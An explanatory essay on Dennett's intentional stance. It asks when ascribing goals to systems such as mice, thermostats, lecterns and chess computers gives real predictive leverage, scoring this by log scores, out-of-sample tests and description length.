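# Predictive leverage and the intentional stance as a reply to goals ascribed after the fact

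## Goals fitted after the fact and three ways of predicting a system

The intentional stance is a way of predicting what a system will do by treating it as a rational agent. We assume that the system has certain beliefs and desires, and expect it to act to satisfy those desires, given its beliefs. People take this stance toward one another without noticing, and also toward dogs, chess programs and, half-seriously, thermostats. The philosopher Daniel Dennett developed the idea from the early 1970s onward. In *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981), he argued that any system whose behaviour the stance predicts reliably and extensively is a believer in the full sense of the word, and that there is nothing more to being one.

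Dennett holds that an observer is entitled to ascribe a goal to a system only when doing so helps to predict what the system does. This also answers an old objection that goals are too easy to ascribe, since an observer can find a goal that any given behaviour served. An ascription's predictive leverage is how much it helps, in accuracy gained or effort saved, compared with a stated alternative.

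### Every behaviour serves some goal

Suppose a man leaves his house and walks to the shop. An observer might say he wanted milk. If he had walked past the shop, the observer could have said he wanted exercise, and if he had stopped halfway and stood in the road for ten minutes, that he wanted to stand in the road for ten minutes. Each of these is a post-hoc goal, meaning one chosen to fit behaviour already seen. The last is also a gerrymandered target, because it merely repeats the behaviour it should explain. Since some goal can be found to fit whatever the man does, saying only that he was pursuing a goal rules nothing out.

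Observers can also fit goals after the fact to machines and lifeless objects. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees, which an observer can describe as having the goal of setting the room to 20 degrees. In the same way, a rock can have the goal of rolling down a hill or of convincing all observers that it is a rock. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) puts a stone in a maze with some cheese. The stone cannot move, so nothing it could do would bring it nearer the cheese, and an observer who asks only whether it did the best it could must conclude that it pursues the cheese perfectly.

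Stating a goal mathematically does not prevent it from being fitted after the fact. On the reasoning in AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, any course of behaviour maximises some function, such as one that rates that history above every other. Abel and colleagues take an even simpler example from work on inferring rewards from behaviour. A reward of zero for everything is consistent with any behaviour, because every choice is then equally good.

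Economists met this problem much earlier, when defining self-interest. Under the theory of revealed preference, an economist who sees someone choose x over y says that the person prefers x and assigns x the higher utility. In *Rational Fools*, Sen (1977) pointed out that these definitions make people maximise their own utility almost inevitably, a "raving altruist" as surely as an egoist. He noted that Joseph Butler, in sermons from the 1720s, had argued against defining a person's interests this way.

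Sen did allow that the theory rules out choosing x over y and then promptly choosing y over x, since no single fixed preference fits both choices. But such inconsistency is hard to establish, because people like variety and because, once some time has passed, an observer can seldom tell it from a change of taste. Sen guessed that, if polled, some economists would call the theory unfalsifiable, others falsifiable and so far unfalsified, and others patently false.

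In psychology, the behaviourist B. F. Skinner made this complaint, and he wanted to do without beliefs and desires altogether. Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, summarises Skinner's suspicion that claims about what an animal wants are too easy to fit to the data. He compares them to the explanation given by Molière's doctor, who attributes the effect of a sleeping powder to its sleep-inducing virtue. Dennett replied by predicting that if a thousand American mathematicians were asked what seven times five is, more than nine hundred would say thirty-five. The prediction assumes that mathematicians can get the answer right and want to, and it could turn out false. Dennett conceded that it makes poor psychology, since it takes for granted the rationality that a psychologist ought to explain. But unlike the claim about the man in the road, it commits the person making it to an outcome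 beforehand.

It is disputed whether that difference is enough. The hope is that predictive success can distinguish a genuine optimizer, which organises its behaviour around a goal, from a system to which an observer has ascribed a contrived goal. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Abel and colleagues are more sympathetic to Dennett, but they treat his test of usefulness as another commitment that the observer brings, and they consider the choice of such commitments arbitrary.

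### One chess computer, three stances

Dennett's example in 1971 was a computer that plays chess. Its opponent can work out its next move in three different ways.

One way is to use physics, which is called taking the physical stance. The opponent would establish the actual state of the hardware and trace the effects of the input energy through it until the machine printed its reply. This always works in principle, but in practice there are too many variables for any calculator to handle, so people reserve the physical stance for breakdowns with an obvious cause. For example, someone might predict that the computer will not respond because it is not plugged in.

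An opponent who has a copy of the program can predict the machine's response more quickly from the design stance, by ignoring what the machine is made of and following the program's instructions for the move just played. The opponent can do this at several levels of detail, treating the machine as an arrangement of strategy-generators and consequence-testers, of multipliers and dividers, or of transistors and switches. All these versions assume that each part will do its job. This assumption saves effort. Almost anyone can tell at a glance when an alarm clock will ring, without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. But if someone has pumped the clock full of liquid helium, one can no longer rely on its design and has to go back to the physics.

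By 1971, according to Dennett, the best chess programs had become too complex for even their designers to predict from the design stance. An opponent's remaining hope was to work out the best move and expect the computer to make it, which is to take the intentional stance. Like the design stance, it assumes that the machine will work as designed, but it also assumes that the design is good. To use it, the opponent needs a list of goals (checkmate, winning pieces, defence), the constraints set by the rules, and some idea of what information the computer has. That information may include facts about the opponent, such as a weakness for exchanging knights and bishops.

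Dennett himself said that these predictions are precarious. They fail when the machine malfunctions, when it works perfectly but its program has a blind spot that someone reading the code might have caught, and when the opponent making the prediction is not good enough at chess to find the best move. Often the stance only narrows the options rather than singling out one move. A typical position has very many legal moves, of which perhaps half a dozen have any merit.

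The machine itself does not determine which stance to take. The same person might use the intentional stance while playing against the computer, the design stance while rewriting its program and the physical stance while repairing it. Accordingly, Dennett's 1971 definition said only that one can explain and predict the behaviour of such systems by ascribing beliefs and desires to them, not that they really have them. Ten years later he made the bolder claim that successful prediction makes a system a true believer, and this is the claim that must be defended against the objection about post-hoc goals.

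### The steps of the intentional stance

Dennett set out the procedure in a definite order, which bears on whether the observer is fitting a goal after the fact. In his example, a mouse can see a cat waiting at a mousehole on the left and cheese at another on the right.

1. Decide to treat the mouse as a rational agent.
2. Work out what beliefs it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose. Dennett's working rule is to ascribe every truth that is relevant to the system's interests and that its experience so far has made available. The mouse therefore believes that there is a cat to the left and cheese to the right.
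3. Work out what desires it ought to have, on the same considerations. One begins with the basic ones, such as survival, food and the absence of pain, and adds desires for whatever the system believes to be a means to them. The mouse wants to eat the cheese and to avoid the cat.
4. Predict that it will act to further those desires in the light of those beliefs. The mouse will go right.

An observer who ascribes a false belief or a self-destructive desire to a system needs a special explanation of how the system acquired it. The observer starts by assuming ideal rationality and revises downward as the facts require.

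The word "ought" is important in this procedure because the observer must work out the mouse's beliefs from what it can see, and its desires from what mice need, before the mouse moves. Someone who waits for the mouse to move and then says it wanted to be on the right has skipped the second and third steps.

Dennett acknowledged, however, that this method has a weakness. When a prediction about a person fails, observers first look for an explanation that preserves the assumption that the person is rational. They may suppose that he didn't hear, doesn't know English, or cares less about the matter than they thought. Many such explanations are correct, since people do mishear. But an observer who can add them without limit can reconcile any ascription with any evidence, which is the same problem as with the man standing in the road. Dennett also granted that ascribing beliefs and desires is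 circular, since one ascribes each partly on the strength of the other. The circle is anchored by the creature's need to survive, the regularities in its behaviour and the assumption that natural selection has designed it well. An observer must therefore also track how often the predictions succeed and fail, because following the steps alone does not answer the objection.

### Keeping score

The scoring uses a few terms from probability and decision theory. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) builds a formal measure on Dennett's idea, and its smallest example is enough to introduce most of these terms. A mouse stands in the middle of a small grid, with cheese equally likely to be on its left or its right. The mouse can see which side the cheese is on, and it moves left or right.

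A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. This mouse's policy is to move toward the cheese with probability 0.8 and away from it with probability 0.2, whichever side the cheese is on.

A *utility function* assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for more preferred outcomes. Here it is +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it, so the mouse averages 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 per trial. Writing the function down is a way of stating a hypothesis to test against the mouse's behaviour, and does not commit anyone to the view that the mouse cares about cheese.

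The *log score* of a hypothesis is the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. The score is zero for an outcome given probability 1, and it falls without limit as the probability approaches zero. Suppose the hypothesis is that the mouse is trying to get the cheese and succeeds four times in five. With natural logarithms, it scores −0.22 each time the mouse gets the cheese and −1.61 each time it doesn't, for an average of −0.50 if the mouse does succeed that often.

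That figure means little without a *baseline*, the goal-free description or random guess that the goal hypothesis must predict better than. Predicting the mouse's moves by coin toss gives each one a probability of one half and a log score of −0.69, so the cheese hypothesis gains 0.19 per move. If the mouse never missed, the gain would be 0.69.

A *bit* is the information needed to settle one choice between two equally likely options, and it is the unit of log scores when the logarithms are to base 2. Predicting the mouse from scratch takes one bit per move. Suppose a chess position offers 48 legal moves, of which only six are good. An opponent who can count on the computer to choose one of the six has cut the possibilities by a factor of eight, and so gains three bits.

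Finally, *fitted* data are the observations that someone used to choose the hypothesis, and *held-out* data are the rest. The gain of 0.19 is a fitted figure, because the competence level of four in five came from the mouse's own behaviour.

An example shows how much this last distinction matters. If the mouse reaches the cheese in eight of ten trials, the cheese hypothesis scores about −5.0 and the coin −6.9. A rival observer could then write down the ten turns in order (left, right, right and so on) and declare that the mouse's goal was to make exactly those turns. This gerrymandered target gets a perfect score of zero. On the fitted data it beats the coin by 6.9, while the cheese hypothesis beats the coin by only 1.9 (though writing out the list takes ten bits, exactly as many as it saves). In ten more trials, the list has no entries left, so its author must guess and gains nothing over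 the coin, while the cheese hypothesis gains another 1.9 if the mouse again reaches the cheese eight times.

One test of any goal is therefore whether it predicts behavior that wasn't used to infer it. This is called out-of-sample prediction. An easy test is to predict ten more trials in the same grid, and a harder one is to predict behavior in novel conditions, which differ in kind from those in which the observer inferred the goal.

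The other question is whether the goal adds anything to a goal-free description, and a goal can fail here even after passing every test on new data. The hypothesis that the broken thermostat has the goal of setting the room to 20 degrees will be right tomorrow and next year, and it will easily outscore an observer who guesses settings at random. But so will the goal-free description that the thermostat is stuck at 20. The goal adds no predictive leverage over that baseline, and much the same is true of the lectern that Dennett used as his own test case. A defender of Dennett's reply needs a "yes" to both questions, and the answer to the question about goal-free descriptions depends on which baseline the observer chooses.

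## Why the lectern does not count: Dennett's argument

In *True Believers*, Dennett started with how widely the intentional stance works. It helps people design traps for mammals, and it also works on birds, fish, reptiles and insects. A clam that believes there is danger keeps its shell shut until it is convinced that the danger has passed. Gardeners in places with late spring storms should plant apple varieties that are cautious about concluding that spring has come. An electrician told Dennett that lightning always wants to find the best way to ground but sometimes falls for a second-best one. He advised protecting a buried water pump by making a better path more obvious to the lightning.

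Dennett declined to sort these cases into things that really have beliefs and things that are merely handy to treat as if they did. He thought that sorting them would either never end or end by decree. Instead, he pointed out that the intentional stance works at least a little even in the worst of these cases, which distinguishes them from objects on which it never works.

The problem is that every object may count as an intentional system. Dennett's example was the lectern in the room where he was speaking. It could be described as a fully rational agent that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to remain there. Such an agent would stay put, as the lectern does. Dennett admitted that if this makes the lectern an intentional system, then anything is one.

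### The lectern's two faults

Dennett disqualified the lectern because ascribing beliefs and desires to it gives us no predictive power that we did not already have. We knew that the lectern would do nothing, and we "tailored the beliefs and desires to fit". He did not separate two different complaints here. One is that the ascription is redundant, because a description without goals already predicts everything the ascription does. The other is that the observer tailored the ascription to behaviour they already knew about.

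Ascribing a goal after the fact and ascribing a redundant goal are separate faults. Suppose a birdwatcher sees a jay bury acorns on four mornings and only then decides that it is storing food. She has fitted the goal after the fact, but she learns something from it if it leads her to expect the jay back in winter to dig them up, and the jay comes. Suppose instead that an engineer designs a thermostat to hold a room at 20 degrees. He states its goal before anyone switches it on, so he has not fitted the goal to its behaviour. The goal is still redundant for anyone with the wiring diagram, who can predict every click without it.

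Comparing the goal with a baseline exposes redundancy, and out-of-sample prediction exposes tailoring. The lectern shows why both tests are needed. Suppose two porters carry it to a storeroom. An agent that wanted to remain at the centre of the civilised world ought to resist or try to get back, and the lectern does neither. Someone defending the interpretation can reply that the lectern now believes the storeroom is the centre, but this is more tailoring. As a safeguard, *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024), a mathematical treatment of Dennett's idea, suggests requiring an interpretation of this kind to be consistent over time. That would stop the defender from making such repairs at will.

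But a more careful defender would have chosen a different goal from the start, which is to stay wherever anyone puts it. Predictions based on this goal will be correct in the storeroom, the car park and anywhere else the porters put the lectern, so no test on new behaviour will refute it. It fails only because we can predict the same behaviour just as accurately, and at least as briefly, by saying that lecterns don't move unless something moves them.

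### Nozick's Martians

Dennett said that people, animals and computers differ from the lectern because the intentional stance often gives us "predictive power we can get by no other method" when we apply it to them. An obvious objection is that our need for the stance is a fact about us. Someone with little mechanical aptitude may find it helpful to think that a thermostat wants the room to be warm, while an engineer doesn't need to. Engineers slip into the stance with more complicated devices, such as remote-controlled space probes, but perhaps this only shows that engineers have limits too.

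The philosopher Robert Nozick illustrated the objection by imagining Martians so intelligent that we are to them as simple thermostats are to engineers. They see brokers and sell orders as swarms of subatomic particles, and they can predict days in advance which ink marks will appear on the tape that reports the closing Dow Jones average, without ever treating anyone as having beliefs. If a believer is whatever one needs the intentional stance to predict, then we are believers to one another but not to the Martians, so whether we have beliefs depends on who is predicting our behavior.

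Dennett had invited this reading. In 1971 he wrote that whether a thing is an intentional system depends on the strategy of whoever wants to predict it. In *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, Stich (2011) quotes another passage, in which the success of the stance is "settled pragmatically". He calls Dennett a self-professed instrumentalist, for whom beliefs and desires are aids to calculation that need not correspond to anything inside the system. In *True Believers* Dennett admitted that he had sometimes encouraged this interpretation and said that he now wanted to discourage it. He held that we are free to adopt the stance or not, but that the facts about how well it would succeed if we did are "perfectly objective".

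Dennett tells two stories to show what the Martians would miss. In one, a stockbroker decides to order 500 shares of General Motors. The Martians predict the exact movements of his fingers as he dials and his vocal cords as he speaks. But indefinitely many other movements, even by other people, would have had the same effect on the market, and Martians who do not see this miss what Dennett calls a real pattern. He compares the order to a spark plug. To understand an engine, one must realise that various other devices could go into the same socket without changing the engine's performance.

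Martians as good at physics as Nozick's could work out what would have happened if the broker had used his other hand, shouted, or sent a clerk, and they could do the same for any other substitute. But their physics would not give them a reason to group these cases together and leave out a call to order lunch, which might involve nearly the same movements. The description "ordering 500 shares" does give a reason. So Dennett has a good argument that the grouping exists and affects what happens next, but he has not found an event that the Martians would fail to predict.

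The other story is a prediction contest between a Martian and an Earthling, who both watch Mrs Gardner answer the telephone in her kitchen. She asks whether the caller is coming home early and bringing the boss to dinner, and tells him to pick up a bottle of wine and drive carefully. The Earthling predicts that within an hour a large metal vehicle with rubber tyres will stop in the drive and two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle in a paper bag. The Martian makes the same prediction, but only by tracing a vast number of physical interactions, including a deceleration at an intersection five miles away that just prevents a collision. The Earthling's success looks like magic to the Martian, who cannot see how the Earthling knew that the human who got out to buy the bottle would get back in.

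Dennett noticed a flaw in his own story. A Martian who competes with the Earthling already treats the Earthling as something that makes predictions and wants to win. He concluded that creatures who predict and communicate cannot avoid taking the intentional stance toward themselves and those they deal with. A member of his audience in Oxford raised a different problem. The Martian could include the Earthling in its physical calculations and so foresee the Earthling's prediction too. Dennett agreed, but said that the prediction would appear in the Martian's results word by word, as on a Ouija board, and that the Martian would still be baffled that a mechanism so cut off from events on the road had produced a true sentence about the car.

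The contest shows how much effort the Earthling saves, but a shortcut need not involve a goal. Anyone can predict that a marble dropped into a mixing bowl will end up at the bottom without supposing that it wants to be there, and a Martian who had plotted every turn of its path might find this prediction equally magical. Dennett therefore also needs the claim that no goal-free shortcut would predict the car's arrival from the telephone call. That is very plausible, since a table linking sounds on the telephone to later movements of cars would have to cover every way of saying the same thing. But the story assumes this claim about the available baselines.

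### Needed by us, or there anyway

Dennett offers two criteria for ascribing a goal to a system, and they lead to different conclusions. The first is that we have no other practical way to predict the system. The second is that its behaviour has an objective pattern that we can detect by taking the intentional stance.

The opponent of the 1971 chess computer had no practical way to predict its reply except to look for the best move. If he has a second computer running the same program, he can play each move on it and see what it does. He now has another practical method, so the original computer no longer has goals by the first criterion, although nothing about it has changed. It still has them by the criterion of an objective pattern, because it still will not take a knight in any position where doing so would lose it a rook.

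However, the pattern criterion is too broad. The lectern's immobility is also an objective regularity, and the stance predicts it without fail. Dennett says that the patterns in human behaviour are describable from the intentional stance "and only from that stance", and this last condition excludes the lectern. Since the Martians predict the same events without the stance, the condition must mean that no other description captures the same pattern, or at least none that is remotely as economical.

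On this reading, the comparison is between descriptions and does not depend on the observer's abilities. The lectern does not count as an intentional system because "it stays where it is" captures everything it does, whereas no list of finger movements captures what it is for a stockbroker to place an order. This is the best version of Dennett's reply to Nozick, though *True Believers* gives no procedure for comparing descriptions.

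Dennett says that the intentional stance works imperfectly, and that there may be no fact about precisely what people believe when they deceive themselves or hold contradictory beliefs. Stich thinks the stance runs into trouble in much more ordinary cases. If a boy at a lemonade stand gives Stich two cents too little in change, Stich assumes that the boy is not yet good at sums, not that he thinks quarters are worth 23 cents or means to cheat him. If Stich is right, some of our success in predicting people comes from knowing the mistakes they tend to make. We can't credit that part to a method that starts from ideal rationality, even if the success is objective.

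### Clams, lightning and thermostats

The electrician's advice applies to houses he has never seen, so he did not tailor lightning's goal to a single strike. But the goal is nearly redundant, because he could give the same advice by saying that the current tends to follow the easier path to ground. The clam is harder to judge because Dennett gives it only one sentence. If it only closes when disturbed and reopens after a quiet interval, that rule predicts its behavior as well as talk of danger and conviction does.

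*Agents and Devices* (2018) bases the comparison on simplicity, using the examples of a falling stone, a thermostat and a game-playing computer from Dennett's later work. Saying that a stone wants to reach the ground does not explain why it follows a parabola rather than some other path, so Newton's laws are the easier way to predict its motion. The thermostat is a borderline case because "if the temperature is below the setting, start heating" and "keep the temperature close to the setting" are about equally simple.

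In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), the computer scientist John McCarthy ascribed to a simple thermostat three possible beliefs (that the room is too cold, too hot or OK) and one goal, that the room should be OK. He conceded that nobody needs these ascriptions to understand how a thermostat works. He still thought them legitimate, partly because thermostats of different makes measure and represent temperature in different ways, while their beliefs stay much the same. Someone who knows only that there is a thermostat on the wall can use the goal, whereas the wiring diagram of one model might not help.

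McCarthy also found such talk useful for repairs. When his house became too hot upstairs, he asked which thermostat had a mistaken belief. Neither did; a controller had tried to shut off the hot water but couldn't because a valve was stuck. He did not think complexity was the deciding factor, since a car is more complex than a thermostat, yet it is hard to ascribe beliefs to a car. He preferred whichever ascription accounts for the behaviour with the fewest beliefs, which leaves stones with none and would leave the lectern with none too.

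Dennett agreed that the thermostat is a degenerate case. One might grant it half a dozen beliefs, for instance that the boiler is on, although McCarthy, who also ascribed beliefs to thermostats, gave them none about whether the heat is on. But a thermostat has no concept of a boiler or of heat. The same mechanism could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train if it were connected to other equipment. Strictly, all we can say is that it believes something is too F or too G, and does K when it wants more F. Its goal concerns room temperature only because someone has attached it to a heat sensor and a boiler.

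Dennett then imagined improving the device. He gave it an eye that can recognise shivering people, and enough geography to infer that it is probably somewhere cold if it learns that it is in Winnipeg in December. He also had it choose and buy the fuel and check the weather stripping. Each addition makes it harder to use the device for anything except keeping a room warm, until in practice only one interpretation of its states is left. He saw no single point in this progression at which real belief begins. The argument implies that the simpler a system's connections to the world are, the more goals ascribed after the fact will fit it equally well.

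### Bennett's unity condition

Jonathan Bennett, a philosopher who considered himself on Dennett's side, wanted a firmer rule that would exclude thermostats. In *Folk-Psychological Explanations* (1991), he proposed what he called the unity condition, under which a system genuinely has a goal only if a single account in terms of that goal covers some class of its behaviour and no single mechanistic generalisation covers that class. A thermostat fails this condition because one mechanism explains all the behaviour covered by "it does what it can to keep the room close to 68 degrees". Its switch closes when its temperature falls to 66 and opens when it rises to 70.

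Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, illustrated the condition with a sea creature that waves its tentacles and brings them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical in the water. All its inputs are of one sensory kind and all its outputs are one kind of movement, so there is no reason to say that it wants food. Another animal might respond to many different sights, sounds and smells by running, climbing, digging or keeping still. All that unites these cases is that the animal has evidence of something it can do to get food, and responds in a way that tends to get it. Ascribing the goal of getting food therefore groups the cases together, and it supports a prediction that no list of reflexes would supply, such as "It will go after that rabbit somehow".

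Bennett used the same method to choose between goals. A monkey that gives a warning cry might want the others to climb trees or to believe that a leopard is nearby. If it cries only when the others would respond by climbing, the simpler goal accounts for every case. To justify the goal about beliefs, an observer would need cries on occasions whose simplest common feature is that the others could use the information about the leopard in some way. Bennett doubted that anyone would ever find such evidence in a nonhuman animal.

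The condition also deals with the Martians better than an appeal to our ignorance does. Bennett insisted that the question is whether a single mechanism exists, even if nobody knows of it. Nozick's Martians could explain each of the animal's hunts by physics, but each hunt would need a separate explanation, and none would cover all the hunts and nothing else. A discovery could still overturn an ascription. If biologists found that one simple mechanism linked the position of a fly to the movement of a chameleon's tongue, Bennett thought that reasonable people would say "Oh, so that's all it was!" The philosopher Christopher Peacocke objected that a creature with only one way of catching flies might still want flies. Bennett replied that such a creature meets his condition if many different cues prompt the movement. If only one cue does, he saw no strong intuition in favour of saying that the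 creature wants flies.

Bennett pointed out, however, that a generalisation can unite cases without supporting predictions. He imagined a man called Joe who hates about forty cities, each for a different reason. They happen to be all and only the cities he knows whose governments have a ward system. The generalisation that Joe hates cities with ward systems unites all the cases so far, but it gives no reason to expect that he will hate the next such city he comes across. Ascribing a goal to an animal can have the same problem if the animal merely happens to contain many mechanisms that lead to food. Bennett therefore required a reason why the mechanisms occur together. Natural selection may have kept them because they led to food, or the animal may learn from experience what gets it food. In either case, an observer who has seen the animal run and climb for food would be entitled to expect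 that it will also dig for food.

*Evolution, Teleology, Intentionality* (Dennett 1993) accepted the point about evolution and learning but doubted that the unity condition separates systems that have goals from those that don't. Dennett wrote that one theorist's unifying concept is another's "inflationary shorthand for a mere disjunction of tropisms", where a tropism is an automatic response to a stimulus. An opponent can always redescribe the hunting animal as a long list of such responses. In his view, no system tracks its goals perfectly, just as no bearing is free of friction, and systems only approximate perfect tracking to different degrees. Bennett himself had said that his condition was a matter of degree.

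Bennett's rule is still an improvement on "no other practical method", because its results don't depend on the observer's computing power. Its weak point is the word "single". AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, contains a network that takes in a position and puts out a move, and *Agents and Devices* notes that this network plays well even without looking ahead. One could call the network a single mechanism, with one kind of input and one kind of output, and under Bennett's rule it would then have no goal. But describing that mechanism would take a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while describing the goal takes only the four words "it wants to win". Bennett counts a generalisation as single if its cases differ only in the settings of a few parameters, but he doesn't say how many are too many. Without a way to measure the length of a description, nobody can apply his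 condition to a system like this one.

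## Real patterns: counting what a description saves

To apply Bennett's condition, an observer needs a way to measure the length of a description. Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, offered a measure taken from the mathematics of data compression. He wanted to say in what sense beliefs and desires are real if nobody can find them as separate objects in the brain, and he compared them to centres of gravity. A centre of gravity is only a mathematical point, but it is useful in physics. Dennett's "lost sock center", the centre of the smallest sphere enclosing every sock he has ever lost, is just as well defined but useless. Similarly, an observer who says that a man's goal was to stand in the road for exactly ten minutes has defined a goal precisely but given no reason to use it.

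The reason to ascribe beliefs and desires is what Dennett called their "enormous predictive leverage". Prediction requires some order in the world to exploit, so he asked when a pattern is real rather than merely apparent.

### Nine hundred dots

Dennett printed six small pictures, which he called frames and labelled A to F. The same program produced them all by printing ten rows of ninety dots, alternating ten black dots with ten white ones, which gives five black squares with gaps between them. He called this pattern bar code. He then added random noise, which spoiled more dots in some frames than in others. Frames A and C have 25% noise, D is almost clean, and the noise in F has wiped out the squares.

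Suppose someone has to send one of these frames to a friend, who must reproduce it exactly. The sender can always go through the dots one at a time, saying whether each is black or white. This list, the bit map, takes 900 bits whatever the frame looks like. For frame D, a shorter message can state the rule and then list the few dots that break it. Dennett's criterion is that a pattern in some data is real if some description of the data is more efficient than the bit map, "whether or not anyone can concoct it". He based this on the mathematician Gregory Chaitin's definition of a random series as one that nothing shorter than a verbatim copy will reproduce.

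The *description length* of a hypothesis is the number of bits needed to state it and list the data's exceptions to it. With an efficient code, listing the exceptions in a frame takes about 900 × H(p) bits, where p is the fraction of dots that break the rule and H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) is the binary entropy.

| Noise | Dots that break the rule | Bits to list them | Bits saved, before paying for the rule |
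|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | 73 | 827 |
| 10% | 90 | 422 | 478 |
| 25% | 225 | 730 | 170 |
| 50% | 450 | 900 | 0 |

The sender also has to state the rule. If that takes 50 bits, a frame with 25% noise takes 780 bits in total and still contains a real pattern, but a frame with 50% noise takes 950 and does not. Dennett accepted this result for frame F, although he knew the same program had produced it. He thought we should take seriously the air of contradiction in talking about an indiscernible pattern.

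The length of a description depends heavily on how efficient the code is. Giving the position of one dot among 900 takes nearly ten bits, so a sender who listed the positions of 225 exceptions would use about 2,200 bits, far more than the bit map. The sender could get down to 730 bits by numbering all the possible sets of 225 dots and transmitting the number of the right one. Few people would think of doing this, but the pattern is still real under Dennett's definition. It would also be real if nobody could see it. Frame B, for example, would look random to us if we translated it into hexadecimal digits, each standing for four dots, because groups of four do not line up with runs of ten.

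Tyler Millhouse, a philosopher of science, illustrated the same point with computer files. Geometry Matters' *Are patterns real or imagined?* reproduces his six images of a checkerboard with increasing noise. Each is 65 KB uncompressed, and the compressed versions are 1, 19, 30, 46, 58 and 65 KB.

McAllister (2026), in *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?*, objects that any set of data is the sum of any pattern you like and a remainder, so every pattern is present in every frame at some level of noise. That is true, but an arbitrary pattern will typically disagree with about half the dots, and then listing the exceptions takes as many bits as the bit map. In his better argument, some cause keeps producing its pattern while we rearrange everything else that affects the data. We could choose this noise so that it hid the pattern and made a bogus one compress the data better. The argument shows that compressibility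 is a property of a particular record, and that a cause can be at work without leaving a compressible trace. A genuine optimizer might likewise pursue its goal so clumsily, or in such difficult surroundings, that describing its behaviour in terms of the goal would save no bits.

### Why a proper name saves nothing

Dennett noted in a footnote that the sender could identify each of the six frames by a letter from A to F, which takes three bits, only if the receiver already had the frames and could look up the right one. A general system would need a name for every possible frame of 900 dots. There are 2⁹⁰⁰ of these, so the names would have to be 900 bits long, the same length as the bit map.

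Counting confirms this. There are fewer than 2⁸⁹¹ strings of 890 bits or fewer, so fewer than one frame in 500 can have a description at least ten bits shorter than the bit map. Most frames have no pattern worth mentioning, and a sender who gives a few favourites short names must give other frames longer ones. Dennett concluded that proper names are the least efficient way to express a generalisation, as in "Alf is tall and Bill is tall and . . .".

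The footnote supplies an answer to gerrymandered targets. To describe behaviour by means of a goal, an observer must pay for two things:

total length = length of the goal + length of the behaviour given the goal

If the mouse's goal was to make exactly the ten turns it made, the behaviour takes no further bits to describe once the goal is given, but stating the goal takes ten bits, so the total description is no shorter. The same is true of a utility function that rates one history above all others, because writing down the function requires writing down that history.

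The reward of zero for everything fails for the opposite reason. It is very short, but knowing that a system values all outcomes equally doesn't help anyone predict what it will do, so describing the behaviour still takes as many bits as the bit map. A goal is useful only if it is short and also shortens the description of the behaviour. Searching for a goal that fits adds to the total length, because an observer who tries 1,000 equally plausible goals and keeps the best needs about ten bits to specify which one it was.

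When we score a goal, we should weigh the length of its own description against the length it saves in describing behaviour. Suñé and Martínez explain the standard notation in *Real patterns and indispensability*. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string S, written K(S), is the length of the shortest program that outputs S, and K(S|T) is the length of the shortest program that outputs S given another string T as input. The information that T carries about S is K(S) − K(S|T). If we scored goals by this quantity alone, the list of the mouse's turns would do as well as any goal could, since a program that has the list need only copy it.

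The footnote deals with tailored goals, but not with redundant ones, such as the lectern's desire to stay wherever anyone puts it. If someone notes every minute for a day whether the lectern has moved, the record is 1,440 noes, and stating the desire takes over a thousand fewer bits than listing them. Dennett's definition requires only that a description be shorter than the bit map, so it gives no reason to reject the desire. Suñé and Martínez want a stricter definition and adopt a principle suggested by the philosophers James Ladyman and Don Ross, under which a pattern is not real if we can ignore it without losing information about the data.

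### Jones and Brown

Often an observer doesn't need an exact copy. For some purposes it is enough to know that a frame is bar code with 25% noise, and then A and C count as the same pattern although their dots differ. The Bactra Review's *Brainchildren* points out that even randomness is easy to compress if one wants to reproduce the statistics of a signal instead of one particular signal, because one can model coin tossing by tossing a coin. So an observer has to say what the description is supposed to reproduce before claiming that a goal saves bits.

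Dennett imagined two people, Jones and Brown, who bet on the next dot in a series. Jones uses a simple pattern, such as bar code, and expects many errors, which he allows for when he looks for odds. Brown has found some order in what Jones treats as noise, so he uses a much more complicated pattern and is wrong only about 5% of the time. Brown says that his pattern is more real and that Jones's is a mere appearance. Jones replies that he would be broke if his pattern were an illusion, and that he is instead getting rich with less work than Brown and may be making more good bets.

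Dennett thought both patterns were real. Which one to use depends on how dangerous an error would be and how much effort one can put into calculation. People make the same trade-off when they use Newton's mechanics instead of Einstein's for everyday engineering.

If Jones is wrong about 25% of the dots in a frame of 900, his exceptions take 730 bits to describe, while Brown's take about 258. Brown's total description is therefore shorter only if his extra rules take up less than 472 bits. In a frame ten times as large, that limit would be ten times as high. If both men bet at even odds and always stake the share of their money that makes it grow fastest, Jones doubles his money about every 5.3 bets and Brown about every 1.4. Jones therefore gets richer than Brown if he can place four bets in the time it takes Brown to work out one.

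So Brown's success does not refute Jones, and we cannot decide which pattern to use from description length alone. Dennett then applied this to two interpreters who ascribe different beliefs to a woman called Ella and sometimes make different predictions.

### A chess player made of cells

Dennett moved from dots to goals using the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway invented. It is played on a grid of square cells, each either on or off. At each step, a cell's next state depends on how many of its eight neighbours are on. If exactly two are on, the cell stays as it is. If exactly three are on, it will be on. Otherwise it will be off.

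Anyone who applies this rule can predict the whole grid without error, so the physical stance works perfectly. But people who watch the grid soon start to describe larger things. A *glider* is a five-cell arrangement that moves diagonally across the grid, changing shape as it goes. An *eater* can destroy a glider in four ticks. These descriptions are riskier than the rule, because stray debris can break an eater, but they allow people to design things. In principle, one could build a computer from gliders and eaters that could run any program. By a calculation Dennett quotes, a self-reproducing machine containing such a computer would need about 10¹³ cells. If each cell were a millimetre wide, the screen would be about three kilometres across.

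Dennett imagined a computer of this kind playing chess against itself. Someone who did not know this would see only a haze of dots, but someone who knew it and had worked out which streams of gliders stood for which moves could predict the next stream by looking for the best move. Dennett called the scale of compression "stupendous", since the alternative is to calculate the states of a few trillion cells through a few hundred thousand ticks.

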